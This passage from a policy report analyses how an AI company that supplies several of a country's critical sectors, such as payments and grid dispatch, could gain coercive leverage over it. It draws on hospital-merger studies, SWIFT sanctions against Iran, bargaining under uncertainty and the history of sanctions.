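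Real mergers of complements can also raise prices because the firms own more than one kind of service. Cooper, Craig and colleagues, in *Are Hospital Acquisitions of Physician Practices Anticompetitive?*, studied hospitals that bought doctors' practices. Fierce Healthcare's *Hospitals' physician practice acquisitions reduce competition, raise prices, analysis finds* reports that when a hospital bought more practices, doctors already at the hospital in the same specialty raised their prices by 9 per cent, which the researchers attributed to weaker competition. The new practices complemented the hospital's wards but were substitutes for its existing doctors. Similarly, if an AI company that supplies the banks took over the grid's supplier, it might also acquire the only firm able to replace it at the banks.

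### Losses that fall on a third sector

Losing two services together can cost more than the sum of losing each alone, even when the services are complements for the people who use them. Ide gives the example of a supermarket that sells three unrelated products. Each product attracts customers who then buy the others too, so all three are complements. If the shop sold only products 1 and 2, a merger of their suppliers would weaken the suppliers. But products 1 and 2 also bring in customers for product 3, and either may attract nearly as many of those customers alone as the two do together, so most of the loss in product 3 sales may come only when both are gone.

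An invented example shows how this can reverse the result. Suppose products 1 and 2 each earn the shop 1 per customer and product 3 earns it 10. The shop gets 100 customers with all three products, 90 if product 1 or 2 is missing, and 50 if both are. Its profit falls from 1,200 to 990 if it loses one of them, and to 500 if it loses both. The joint loss is 700, while the two separate losses add up to only 420. Now suppose the shop doesn't sell product 3, and gets 40 customers with both remaining products and 20 with only one. Losing one product would then cost it 60 and losing both would cost it 80, which is less than the two separate losses combined (120).

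The same thing could happen to the country whose shops need both electricity and payments. Suppose its hospitals have diesel generators but little stored fuel. If the grid fails, they order more diesel and pay for it electronically. If payments fail, they use electricity from the grid. If both fail, the generators run out of fuel, which costs another 30 million. Losing either service alone still costs 20 million in lost trade, but losing both now costs 50 million instead of 20 million, which is more than the two separate losses combined (40 million). Someone who studied only the shops would wrongly conclude that one supplier of both services had no more leverage than two separate suppliers.

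A merger can raise the suppliers' leverage over one buyer and reduce it over another, because the effect depends on what else each buyer has. Ide points to a 1998 hospital merger in North Carolina, after which two insurers paid substantially more, one paid the same and another paid notably less. He considers this only suggestive, since little is known about how the insurers differed. If his explanation is right, an AI company could have a large joint threat against one country and none against its neighbour, even if both buy the same services.

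### Evidence from hospital mergers

Hospitals in different towns don't compete for the same patients, so their mergers offer a test of whether suppliers can gain leverage across markets. Vistnes and Sarafidis (2013), in *Cross-Market Hospital Mergers*, proposed that employers could link these markets. Dafny and colleagues illustrate the idea with an employer whose staff are spread over ten local markets, each with three hospitals of equal size. The employer would probably keep a health plan that lacked one of the thirty hospitals, but would be much more likely to drop a plan that lacked a chain with a hospital in every market. The insurer therefore loses little if one hospital leaves, but may lose the employer's business if the whole chain does.

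Testing this is difficult because hospitals that merge may differ from those that don't. Dafny and colleagues therefore studied bystanders, hospitals that belonged to a merging chain but were probably not the reason for the merger. They compared price changes at bystanders with those at control hospitals unaffected by mergers, using two samples. The first came from mergers that the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition authority, had investigated because some of the hospitals were local rivals. They dropped the closest pair of rivals and followed the chains' other hospitals. The second, broader sample covered mergers between 2002 and 2012. It excluded the largest acquired hospitals and any hospital that gained a partner within 30 minutes' drive, so nearly all the remaining hospitals were on the acquiring side.

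Hospital prices rose 7 to 9 per cent when a chain gained a hospital in a different market but the same state, according to the summary of the paper's 2018 revision. (The estimate from the broader sample is roughly 10 per cent.) Prices did not rise significantly when the new hospital was in another state. This fits the theory, because an employer is more likely to have staff near both hospitals if they are in the same state. Within a state, hospitals that had gained a partner 30 to 90 minutes away charged 19 per cent more than the controls four years after the merger, while those with more distant partners charged a statistically insignificant 3 per cent more.

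Prices did not rise when large hospital chains bought other large chains. Dafny and colleagues suggest that such mergers may save more money, or that employers would already have refused a health plan that lacked either chain. In the second case, the chains would resemble the electricity and payments services, each of which could stop all trade on its own.

Lewis and Pflum (2017), in *Hospital systems and bargaining power*, instead studied the acquired hospitals, using 81 acquisitions by chains from outside the local market between 2000 and 2010. Prices at these hospitals rose by about 17 per cent more than at hospitals that stayed independent, though Dafny and colleagues report the result as 17 to 18 per cent. Nearby rivals raised their prices by about 8 per cent.

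But Lewis and Pflum cautiously favour a different explanation, because the price rises remained large even when the new partners were so far away that few employers would need both hospitals. They suspect that chains are better at negotiating and pass this ability on to the hospitals they buy. The hospital would then get a larger share of whatever the insurer stands to lose, and the joint loss need not exceed the sum of the separate losses. This explanation works less well for the hospitals Dafny and colleagues studied, which mostly belonged to established chains that had bought a single hospital and probably had little to learn from it. It also doesn't explain why prices rose more when the partners were closer, since most insurers operate across a whole state.

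In *Cross-Market Hospital Mergers*, the antitrust lawyer Brennan (2019) questions the theory as well as the data. He doubts that losing two hospitals would typically hurt an insurer more than twice as much as losing one, because staff in each town care only about their own hospital and the employer presumably values staff in both towns equally. This objection assumes that employers react in proportion to the number of unhappy staff. But an employer has to either keep a plan or drop it, and two gaps in the network may make it switch when one would not. Brennan also notes that an employer could buy a separate plan for each town, which would break the link between the two hospitals. Dafny and colleagues accept this but argue that employers seem to prefer a single set of plans.

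His criticisms of the data are harder to dismiss. Neither study had the prices that hospitals and insurers negotiated, so both estimated them from revenue. Dafny and colleagues couldn't identify the employers that supposedly linked the markets. Hospitals 30 minutes apart may also be local competitors. When Dafny and colleagues required hospitals to be at least 45 minutes apart, they found a similar price rise but estimated it much less precisely.

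*New evidence on the impacts of cross‐market hospital mergers on commercial prices* (Arnold, King and colleagues, 2024) measured prices by what three large insurers and their patients paid. It compared 214 hospitals that had acquired others more than 50 miles away with 955 that took no part in any merger. After six years, the acquirers' prices were 12.9 per cent higher relative to the controls, with a wide confidence interval of 0.6 to 26.6 per cent. Average prices rose almost equally in both groups over the whole study period, by 40 and 39 per cent, so the result depends on how the researchers adjusted for the timing of mergers and other differences.

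Arnold and colleagues found no sign that mortality or readmission rates improved, so better care is unlikely to explain the higher prices. But they found that mergers across state lines raised prices as much as mergers within a state. This contradicts Dafny and colleagues' result. It also removes part of the case for Dafny and colleagues' mechanism, unless national insurers and employers link hospitals over much longer distances. Arnold and colleagues don't claim to know which mechanism is responsible.

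More recent work suggests several reasons why hospital mergers across markets can raise prices. For *Hospital Consolidation Across Geographic Markets*, Gudiksen, Cabellero and colleagues (2025) interviewed employers, insurers and others involved in negotiations with large chains. Interviewees said that employers wanted broad, stable networks and gave insurers little support in disputes, which made it harder for insurers to hold out for lower prices. The chains also made wide use of restrictive contract terms. *Mergers with Intermediation* (Dranove, Vatter and Kim, 2026) found that some price rises occur where insurers sell to employers with staff in both hospitals' markets, but that many occur without much overlap of this kind. It suggests that contracting costs, employers' rules about access to hospitals and perhaps poor management may account for many of the others.

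The studies make it fairly likely that suppliers can gain from mergers across markets, but it is much less certain that a larger joint loss is the usual reason. They are even weaker evidence about coercion, because a hospital that declines to renew an insurer's expired contract may only be refusing a sale. The studies measure prices, so they can't show whether a buyer would give up something like a safety rule, how often the hospitals threatened to leave, or whether the insurers believed them. Insurers also lose money because their customers can move to another insurer, whereas a country's losses would come from damage to its own economy and services. And a government can pass a law or take over a service, which an insurer can't do.

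### How AI deployments could create a joint loss

Shared emergency staff are probably the most obvious way for an AI deployment to make the joint loss larger than the sum of the separate losses. If banks and power companies let go the people who used to do the work, a country may end up relying on the same small group of engineers for both. Keeping a second team would reduce the joint loss in the earlier example from 20 million to 6 million, but neither sector has much reason to pay for one. The bank regulator can correctly conclude that the existing team can run payments, and the energy regulator can correctly conclude that it can run dispatch. The extra 14 million is emergent leverage, and a stress test of either sector alone would not reveal it.

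Losing two sectors together also does more damage than losing each alone when both rely on the same backup provider. Suppose the banks and the power companies each have a contract with a second AI company, which has enough computing capacity to replace the main supplier in only one sector. Each contract works if only one service stops. If both stop, the backup company must choose between its customers or offer both a worse service. It could also charge more, which would give it some of the main supplier's leverage. The problem is worse if the main supplier cuts off several countries that use the same backup.

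When one sector's failure spreads to another, the effect on the joint loss depends on whether a single failure is enough to start the spread. Suppose a power cut also stops payments, so that losing dispatch costs 20 million, including 8 million from lost payments. Losing payments alone costs 8 million, but losing both still costs 20 million, less than the 28 million sum of the separate losses. The dispatch supplier gains no leverage by taking over payments, because it could already stop them. Other failures spread only when two services stop together, which pushes the joint loss above the sum. For example, a hospital that can use the grid or buy diesel loses power only when both the grid and payments fail. To distinguish these cases, a list of sectors that depend on each other must also record which alternatives still work after each failure.

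A supplier can use a joint loss as leverage only if it can threaten to stop both services. Hospital chains can do this by refusing to sign separate contracts, and other large suppliers do the same. Ide describes how Delhaize, a Belgian supermarket chain, had to stop stocking nearly 300 Unilever products in 2009 after the two companies failed to agree. If an AI company's contracts with the banks and the grid end in different years, the company may have to break one to make a joint threat. But if both sectors use the same model through the same servers, withdrawing that model stops both services at once, whether or not anyone planned to link them.

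The advantage of serving both sectors may also be short-lived. In the first weeks after a cut-off, the country with one emergency team loses far more from two simultaneous failures than it would from the same failures a year apart. Given time, it could train a second team or find another backup provider, so the joint loss increases its sensitivity more than its vulnerability.

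## What a central position lets a supplier see and cut off

So far in this report, each supplier has known exactly how much a cut-off would harm the country, and has been able to withhold only its own service. A supplier at the centre of a network may also be able to watch what passes through, which would help it judge how badly a target needs the network, and to cut the target off from everyone else who uses it. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) call the use of such a position weaponized interdependence. Their theory concerns states, but Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the term as a condition in which an "actor" can exploit its place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage, which would also cover a company.

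### Why networks grow hubs

In network theory, banks or computers are nodes and the connections between them are ties. A hub is a node with far more ties than most. Farrell and Newman argue that businesses create hubs in pursuit of profit or efficiency, without meaning to give any government a political tool. SWIFT, the cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks, is one such hub. In 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions. Connecting every pair directly would take about 60 million links, but connecting each institution to a central service takes only 11,000.

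Hubs tend to grow. A messaging service becomes more useful to each bank as more banks use it, so newcomers choose the one that most others have joined. Organisations at the centre also learn more, and others connect to them to share in what they know. Once a hub is large, even a competitor with a better product has to get many users to move at the same time, because a bank that switched alone would have hardly anyone to send messages to.

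Keohane and Nye expected global networks to have several hubs and to become less lopsided over time. Farrell and Newman think that finance and the internet have become more lopsided, though they exempt commodities that many sellers supply without shared infrastructure.

AI services may not develop hubs for the same reasons. A grid operator gains little from banks using the same model, so it could change supplier without waiting for them. Economies of scale can still leave a few suppliers with most of the customers, but customers who depend on the same supplier don't need it to reach one another. They would need it if the banks' AI agents and the grid's did business through that supplier's platform. If the supplier then cut off the grid operator, the operator would lose its connection to the banks as well as its own AI service.

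### What a state needs in order to use a hub

A state can exploit a hub only if it has physical or legal authority over it, and the laws and agencies to use that authority. If the hubs lie in two jurisdictions, the two governments may have to act together. A state that meets these conditions can collect information that passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also limit or penalise other parties' use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

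Having one of these powers doesn't guarantee the other. Many of the largest internet companies are American, and the United States made full use of this to gather intelligence. Under the PRISM programme, it could compel technology companies to hand over records about foreigners. But it had few legal means of making those companies cut foreign users off, and several administrations believed an open internet served American interests. In Europe, privacy laws limit what data commercial internet providers may collect or store, which makes it harder for governments there to exploit the panopticon effect.

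The same split could occur with AI. A government might have the power to forbid an AI company from serving a country but not to read that country's data, or the reverse. The company that hosts the system often has the technical means to cut off service and to read the data, subject to its contracts and the law.

### SWIFT and the sanctions on Iran

In the 1970s, the bank now called Citibank developed its own messaging system and hoped other banks would adopt it. European banks and Citibank's American competitors worried about depending on it, so a group of them founded SWIFT as an alternative in 1973. They put its headquarters near Brussels to stay clear of the rivalry between New York and London. SWIFT sent its first message in 1977, and by the turn of the millennium nearly all major financial institutions used it. In 1997, the European Commission found that SWIFT held a monopoly and pressed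 it to open its membership, which led still more institutions to depend on it.

Governments first became interested in the data SWIFT held. In 1992, the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, asked SWIFT for access to its records. SWIFT refused, saying it only carried messages, like a telephone company. When the FBI tried to subpoena data, SWIFT appealed to friends in the US Treasury, as Farrell told Krugman in *Henry Farrell and Abe Newman on Weaponized Interdependence* (2026). At the time, the Treasury saw protecting the financial system from US security agencies as part of its job.

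After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Treasury reversed its position and served subpoenas on SWIFT. SWIFT found these hard to resist because it kept a complete copy of its data in Virginia. The Treasury used the records to trace the financing of terrorism, and the programme stayed secret until the *New York Times* reported it in 2006. European politicians objected on civil liberties grounds, but the dominant coalition in the European Union quietly accepted the programme as long as the United States shared what it found.

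SWIFT came into use as a chokepoint in 2012. That January, an American pressure group, United Against Nuclear Iran, accused SWIFT of helping Iran to finance a nuclear weapons programme. On 2 February, the Senate Banking Committee adopted language that would have let the United States sanction SWIFT if it kept serving Iranian banks. In March, the EU prohibited messaging services from dealing with the banks on its sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected those banks, including Iran's central bank.

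This was issue linkage, because access to a banking service now depended on a concession about nuclear technology. Iran made reconnection a priority in the negotiations that followed, and the 2015 nuclear agreement provided for it. That is some evidence that the threat had force, but the SWIFT cutoff was one part of a larger set of sanctions, and Farrell and Newman don't try to separate its effect from the rest. When the United States left the agreement in 2018, it wanted the banks disconnected again. The EU was opposed, but SWIFT removed key Iranian institutions anyway, saying it was acting to keep the financial system stable.

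The United States and the EU held the power over Iran. SWIFT wanted nothing from Iran, and for most of the 1990s it had resisted governments that wanted its help. Control of this hub, rather than the size of their own markets, gave the United States and the EU their power, because it let them restrict Iran's dealings with third countries too. Farrell and Newman argue that if the United States and the EU could only have closed their own markets, Iran could have turned to financial partners elsewhere.

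### What information adds to a threat

Suppose that losing a service would cost a target either 4 million or 12 million, with equal probability. The target knows which, believes the supplier's threat, and accepts any demand that costs it no more than the cut-off would. A supplier that can't tell the two cases apart could demand 4 million and always get it, but it would average 6 million by demanding 12 million, which the target would refuse half the time. The target would refuse any amount in between just as often, and the supplier would collect less. A supplier that knows the target's loss can demand exactly that amount, so it averages 8 million and the target never refuses.

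In this case the supplier gains the extra 2 million because its information prevents a cut-off that would have benefited nobody. The gain doesn't come from the target, which loses 8 million on average whether or not the supplier has the information, because the cut-off costs the target 4 million when it refuses.

The target does lose more to an informed supplier if the larger loss is less likely. With a one in four chance of the 12 million loss, an uninformed supplier demands 4 million, since asking for 12 million would bring only 3 million on average. A target that would have paid 12 million therefore pays only 4 million, because the supplier can't distinguish it from targets with more to fall back on. An informed supplier can identify that target and demand 12 million. The supplier's average gain rises from 4 million to 6 million, and the target's average loss rises by the same amount.

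Real information is seldom perfect. If the two losses are again equally likely and the supplier has a clue that is right 80 per cent of the time, it demands 12 million when the clue points to 12 million and 4 million when it points to 4 million, and averages 6.8 million. A clue that is right less than two thirds of the time is useless here, because the supplier would demand 12 million whatever the clue. Even when the clue points to 4 million, the chance that the loss is really 12 million is above one in three, so demanding 12 million still brings in more than 4 million on average.

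Information can also help a supplier choose when to apply pressure. When payments and dispatch shared one team of emergency engineers, the dispatch supplier had far more leverage while the team was busy with payments. A company that supplied both would know the team was busy as soon as its payments service failed, while one that supplied only dispatch might find out too late.

### What an AI system could learn in one sector about another

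An AI system that clears payments might see whether the grid operator pays a second supplier to stand by, or still employs enough people to run the control room by hand. Those records would be a good indication of whether a cut-off would cost the country 4 million or 12 million. This is an inference from what the US Treasury learned from SWIFT's data, not a finding about any AI company. Banks and accountants have long held such records, but AI might make the records more useful by reading contracts, emails and minutes on a scale that human staff could not.

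Who learns this depends on how the system is set up. A single agent with one memory could make the connection itself. Separate copies of a model could make it only if they exchanged messages or shared stored records. The company could also make it by comparing the copies' logs, and a state could order the company to hand those logs over.

Data separation means keeping the banks' records apart from the grid's, so that no person or program can read both. It doesn't have to be perfect; in the example above, it only has to make the supplier's clue wrong more than a third of the time. Its weakness is that whoever makes the rule can change it. In 2000, SWIFT's customers had good reason to think their records were safe from American investigators, but a year later the Treasury had reversed its position. Where the data is stored also matters, as SWIFT's copy in Virginia shows.

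Encryption protects data against some of these parties but not others. According to Farrell and Newman, American agencies compelled technology companies to hand over data and also tapped the links between Google's sites in different countries without Google's consent. Encrypting the links makes tapping harder, but a government can still compel a company that holds the keys, and an AI supplier normally needs readable data for its model to work on. Methods that keep data unreadable to the supplier even during processing would help, but the supplier could probably still see how much each customer uses the service and when. If the grid operator's use fell sharply every Sunday night, the supplier might guess that the operator was testing a fallback.

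With separate deployments, the banks and the grid operator each run their own copy of the system, perhaps on their own servers. This can greatly limit what the supplier sees while leaving it able to stop the service. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) points out that countries buying American AI can decide how to configure it, but the advanced chips, leading models and cloud infrastructure it depends on remain American in origin or under American control. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* adds that this control is strongest when an American company still hosts the model, and weakest once the technology has spread beyond its reach. A single order can still stop two deployments that share no data if both run in the same company's data centre.

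Issue linkage does not require data. A company that could read none of its customers' records could still threaten to stop processing payments unless the government dropped a rule about the power grid, though it would have to guess how much to demand.

### When other states have chokepoints too

In Farrell and Newman's 2019 account, the United States does most of the coercing. In their 2025 Foreign Affairs article, *The Weaponized World Economy*, they argue that after more than two decades of using chokepoints unilaterally, the United States now has to defend itself against countries with chokepoints of their own. The main example is China's hold over rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics. In June 2025, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that China had cornered the market. Farrell and Newman describe the Trump administration as easing its threats to stop others from crippling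 parts of the American economy. Setser, in *Weaponizing Interdependence*, considers China's response to American tariffs a more important precedent than the tariffs themselves, although he thinks the United States still has unrivalled economic leverage.

Oil is a harder case for the theory. In 2019, Farrell and Newman cited it as a market too diversified to have a single point of control. Yet Krugman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2026) lists Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which was meant to make the United States call off its war, as an instance of weaponized interdependence. About a fifth of the world's oil consumption passed through the strait in 2023, according to Wood's *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power* (2026). Oil had many sellers, but a large share of them shipped by the same route. An AI market could also look more diversified than it is if a country bought models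 from four companies that all rented computers from one cloud provider.

Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend*, an article from June 2026, defines AI coercion as using or withholding AI systems, networks or hardware to influence another nation. It warns that AI is becoming embedded in power grids, finance, healthcare, logistics and defence. It considers private companies as well as states, and gives the example of Elon Musk, whose decisions about where to provide Starlink, his satellite internet service, affected the battlefield in Ukraine. It also predicts that governments will press AI companies based in their territory to serve foreign policy.

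The article's claim that "the mere fact of dependence creates leverage" is weaker, since a supplier has little leverage over a country that can quickly replace it. The article's case for worrying about AI also doesn't depend on its contrast with commodities, which it describes as having relatively few chokepoints even though it later calls Hormuz a chokepoint for a fifth of the world's oil and gas.

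A Just Security article recommends that friendly states make agreements to guarantee access to AI, modelled on the International Energy Agency. Industrial countries set up the agency after the 1973 oil crisis and agreed to hold emergency reserves and act together when supplies failed. AI service can't be stockpiled as oil can, so the nearest equivalent is probably a stored copy of a model, with enough chips and electricity to run it and people who know how. The article also advises countries to become indispensable to some part of the AI supply chain, which would let them make a threat in return, as rare earths did for China in 2025.

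### How targets respond

Each use of a chokepoint gives other countries a reason to build a way around it, as Farrell and Newman expected from the start. When the United States cut the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE off from its suppliers, the Chinese government began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. Russia became interested in alternative payment systems after Western countries threatened to disconnect it from SWIFT during the 2014 Ukraine crisis. In 2018, Germany's foreign minister called for European payment channels less exposed to American pressure. Farrell and Newman see defection by allies as the greater danger to American power, because European states are the most likely to control important hubs or be able to set up credible alternatives.

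Such responses can take a long time. SWIFT was still worth using against Iran in 2018, six years after the first disconnection, and Farrell and Newman doubted whether the EU could build a replacement. AI customers might leave faster, since each can switch suppliers independently. Prospect's *Trump's Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026) predicts that American bans and threats will lead governments worldwide to develop their own AI tools, possibly from Chinese code. It appeared shortly after the United States lifted an export ban on Anthropic's most advanced models. CEPA, a think tank, says the ban caused weeks of uncertainty. Chicago Policy Review also expects broad or unpredictable restrictions to push allies towards their own systems or towards China, and argues that American leverage will last only while American AI stays far enough ahead to be worth the risk.

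A state may accept this drawback if it expects to need its leverage only briefly. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, a post in the newsletter Programmable Mutter that accompanied the 2025 article, Farrell attributes such a bet to the Biden administration. Key officials thought that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, might be close and would give a decisive advantage to whoever built it first. If so, it mattered little that export restrictions would lead China to make its own chips, because the United States would already have won. Farrell doubted that such AI was near and that any country could control future technologies for as long as the plan required. AI has advanced quickly since then, which weakens the first objection but not the second.

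Surveillance is harder for its targets to notice than a cut-off. Iran knew at once that it had lost access to SWIFT, but the US Treasury read SWIFT's records for years before the public found out. Surveillance can also provoke a reaction, but only after someone exposes it. When Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, the United States passed legal reforms and tried to reassure its allies. Countries that depend on a foreign AI supplier may therefore prepare for a cut-off long before they try to limit what the supplier can learn about them.

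## Why linked threats often fail

A supplier with a lot of leverage can still fail to get what it asks for, even if it knows exactly how much leverage it has. In the example of the payments service and the grid safety rule, the government compared a possible loss of 80 million with a certain loss of 50 million, assuming that dropping the rule would keep the service running.

Suppose instead that the chance of a cut-off is *p* if the government refuses and *r* if it complies. Complying costs 50 million for certain and reduces the chance of losing 80 million from *p* to *r*, so it is worthwhile only if

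80(*p* − *r*) > 50.

With *p* at 90 per cent and *r* at 10 per cent, the left side is 64 and the threat works. With *r* at 30 per cent, the left side is 48, below the 50 at which the government values the rule, so the government refuses even though it is just as sure that the company will carry out the threat. A threat can also fail because carrying it out would hurt the supplier, which lowers *p*. Other threats fail because the target values the rule at more than 50 or finds a way to lose less than 80.

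### What the threat costs the supplier

Once the government has refused, stopping the service leaves the rule in force and loses the company its fees. If the company goes ahead anyway, it is most likely doing so to influence other customers who are watching. Suppose leaving would cost it 20 million in fees, but a reputation for carrying out its threats would win it concessions worth 5 million in each of nine other countries. It would then gain by leaving. But those nine governments would also learn that the service can disappear over an unrelated quarrel, and some of them would start looking for another supplier.

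The government can't see these sums, and a bluffing company will say the same things as one that isn't bluffing. *Investing in the Peace* (Gartzke, Li and Boehmer 2001) traces wars to a similar problem. In its example, two states dispute 100 dollars. Each has an even chance of winning a fight, and fighting costs each of them 20 dollars. A fight is therefore worth 30 dollars to each state, and both would prefer any split that gives each more than 30. Now suppose that one state's cost of fighting could be anything from 0 to 40 dollars, and only that state knows the figure. It gains by claiming that the cost is low, so the other state has reason to doubt the claim, and they may fight even though a bargain was available.

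A party can show that it is serious by accepting a loss that a bluffer would avoid. Gartzke and colleagues argue that economic ties help keep the peace mainly because states can show they are serious by damaging their own trade and investment instead of fighting. An AI company could similarly stop the payments service for a day. The government would then take the next threat more seriously, but the banks would also begin preparing for it.

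Linkage tends to increase what the supplier would lose by carrying out its threat. The company turned to payments because its threat to stop dispatch was too weak, but the service a country needs most is often one that earns its supplier a lot. A company that already uses its leverage to charge high fees, as Wagner assumes, would lose even more by leaving.

### The promise to stop

When the United States returned Okinawa to Japan, it could no longer use the threat of keeping the island as leverage. By contrast, a company that uses its control of a payments service to win a concession from a government still has that leverage afterward, and it has learned that the government will give in.

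The government can protect itself by making its concession reversible. If it suspends the safety rule only while the service runs, the company loses that concession if it stops the service to press a second demand. This doesn't work if the concession is hard to undo, as when the grid operator has let its engineers go. A long contract with a large penalty for withdrawal may also help, provided a court can make the company pay.

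The record of sanctions gives targets some reason to doubt that the pressure will end if they comply. *The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025) lists 1,547 cases between 1950 and 2023 and reports that governments seldom lift sanctions. This is only weak evidence of broken promises, since many of those sanctions may remain because the target never complied.

### Who inside the supplier has to agree

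In the chapter that follows *Interdependence in World Politics*, Keohane and Nye argue that strong states often find linkage difficult, contrary to the traditional theory that they could prevail on issues where they were weak by tying them to issues where they were strong. Linkage requires some domestic groups to give something up for the benefit of others. Companies, unions and government departments resist having their interests traded off, and some have allies in the other country's government. Keohane and Nye found it hard to imagine a strong state linking concessions on monetary policy to concessions on the use of the oceans. They expected poor, weak states to link issues more freely, partly because their domestic interests are less complex.

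Keohane and Nye thought that linkage by strong states could sometimes succeed. During the Cold War, the United States used its allies' wish for protection, especially West Germany's, to gain ground in trade and monetary talks. Keohane and Nye also expected a state with a centralised political tradition, such as France, to make better use of uneven dependence than a divided state with more resources.

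The Okinawa case shows how much effort it can take to overcome such resistance. According to Musgrave, Nixon wanted limits on Japanese textiles because Southern mill owners had helped him win the 1968 election, and he privately admitted that textiles were not worth the trouble economically. His economic advisers opposed the idea. The State Department feared that a hard bargain would wreck relations with Japan, and Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, stalled until Nixon ordered him to help. Nixon bypassed the State Department by having Kissinger negotiate secretly with Kei Wakaizumi, a private envoy of Japanese Prime Minister Eisaku Sato.

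In November 1969, Prime Minister Sato agreed to restrain textile exports, but he met resistance from textile exporters, who were an important part of his coalition, and almost two years passed without a settlement. In September 1971, Nixon set a deadline of 15 October and declined to say what would happen if Japan missed it. Japan signed that day, and the Senate approved the return of Okinawa on 10 November. By then Japan was also under pressure from the import surtax Nixon had imposed in August and from tariffs threatened in Congress, so it is hard to say how much linking Okinawa to textiles contributed to the result.

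The same administration refused to try this on Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea, whose textiles posed a similar threat to the American industry. In April 1971, Treasury Secretary John Connally suggested threatening to withdraw American troops. Nixon and Kissinger rejected the idea at once, and Nixon told Connally it would interfere with "another, much bigger game". They were secretly preparing an opening to Communist China, which Connally didn't know about, and wavering over Taiwan's security could have upset those plans. The United States also wanted to revise a car trade agreement that favoured Canadian factories, but it lacked leverage because it couldn't credibly threaten to stop defending its neighbour. Musgrave concludes that a president's independence may matter more for refusing a link than for forcing one.

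Kissinger's linkage policy towards the Soviet Union had less success. He wanted to make trade and progress on arms control depend on Soviet restraint in the Third World. In 1974, though, American groups worked with Congress to make the trade agreement conditional on the Soviet Union letting more Jews emigrate. Emigration had already risen from about 400 people in 1968 to nearly 35,000 in 1973, while Kissinger was pressing the matter quietly. Soviet leaders found the public condition humiliating and rejected the agreement. The Soviet Union later intervened in Angola and Ethiopia.

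Congress had in effect already used the trade agreement to press a different demand, so the United States could no longer use it to secure Soviet restraint in Africa. Congress had also shown the Soviet Union that meeting Kissinger's terms would not settle the matter, which means a high *r* in the earlier inequality. Arms control was a poor threat too, because the United States also wanted it. When President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, proposed delaying an arms treaty over Soviet conduct in the Horn of Africa, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance objected that the treaty was too important to risk.

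Supplier groups face the same difficulty. Weber (2019) found in *The Imposition and Effectiveness of Sanctions* that the European Union is less likely to impose sanctions, and imposes milder ones, when its members' economic ties with the target differ more. A target that knows this has good reason to doubt a European threat. Corporate lobbying also made American sanctions against China and Russia weaker than expected from those countries' trade with the United States. Sabatini and Isard (2025) report that even after governments agree on a policy, they have trouble coordinating it across countries and departments.

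### Targets that care more, adapt or hit back

The embargo on Japan in 1940 and 1941 shows that a threat can fail even when the target is extremely vulnerable. The United States first restricted aviation fuel, then scrap iron and steel. In July 1941 it froze Japanese assets, which soon stopped almost all oil sales to Japan. Japan bought roughly four fifths of its oil from the United States, and its reserves would last perhaps two years. The United States wanted Japan to withdraw its forces from Indochina and from China, where it had been at war since 1937, in return for renewed trade.

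Japan's leaders valued those conquests more than peace with the United States, and giving them up seemed a greater loss than even the enormous one the embargo imposed. Since their oil reserves were shrinking, waiting would only weaken them, so in December they attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to capture the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. Historians disagree about whether President Roosevelt meant to cut off all the oil, or whether the officials who ran the freeze did so by refusing to release money for purchases. If the officials were responsible, the United States also did not fully control its own threat.

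The way a demand is made can affect how hard it is to accept. Japan insisted in 1969 that the textile promise stay secret and that the two leaders discuss textiles and Okinawa on different days, so that Sato would not seem to be trading one for the other. Soviet leaders, by contrast, had to respond to an American law, which was public. A public threat is more believable because the supplier would find it harder to abandon, but it is also harder for the target to give in to.

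Most targets adapt without going to war. *Geoeconomic Pressure* (Clayton, Coppola and colleagues, 2025) used language models to classify what companies and stock analysts said about tariffs, sanctions and export controls. Companies affected by export controls reported, on balance, more research and more investment at home. Chinese technology firms said they were buying some chips from Samsung and other Asian suppliers and developing replacements for products they could no longer get. Nvidia and ASML, through which the United States applied the pressure, reported losing sales in China.

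Russia adapted partly by trading with other countries. Yalcin and colleagues estimate that the sanctions of 2022 and 2023 reduced its trade with the countries that imposed them by about 24 per cent, relative to its trade with countries that didn't. Russia's trade with India, China and Turkey became cheaper, possibly by enough to make up for the loss. Some companies from sanctioning countries also made it easier for Russia to adapt. In a 2017 survey that Weber reports, European firms with assets in Russia that they couldn't easily put to other uses tended to increase their business there.

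### How often economic threats succeed

Sanctions are probably the closest thing to a record of linked threats, since governments often restrict trade to change a policy on something else, such as human rights. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases, of which 740 concerned something other than trade. The other 672 were purely trade disputes, so any success rate for the whole set mixes linked threats with ordinary ones.

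Most estimates of the success rate of imposed sanctions lie between a quarter and a third. The New York Times (2022) reported that sanctions had fully achieved 35 per cent of their goals, and quoted two economists behind the Global Sanctions Data Base who warned that such judgements are partly subjective. An influential older count by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott gave 34 per cent for 1900 to 1990, but only 24 per cent for sanctions that began after 1973. Robert Pape re-examined their cases and accepted just 5 per cent as successes. Governments do not seem to have improved with practice, since Weber and Schneider (2022) found no rise in the overall success rate between 1989 and 2015 in their study of 326 sanctions threatened or imposed by the European Union, the United Nations and the United States.

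These figures may make economic pressure look weaker than it is, because a government doesn't have to carry out a threat that works. Imagine two governments that each threaten 100 targets and always impose sanctions on those that refuse. In both groups, 40 targets would lose more from sanctions than from conceding. The other 60 would rather hold out, but 6 of them will find the sanctions worse than they expected and give in. If every target believes the first government, 40 concede immediately and it imposes sanctions on the other 60, with 6 successes, or 10 per cent. If no target believes the second government, it imposes sanctions on all 100, with 46 successes. Both governments end up with 46 concessions, but in a study of imposed sanctions the second would appear more than four times as effective.

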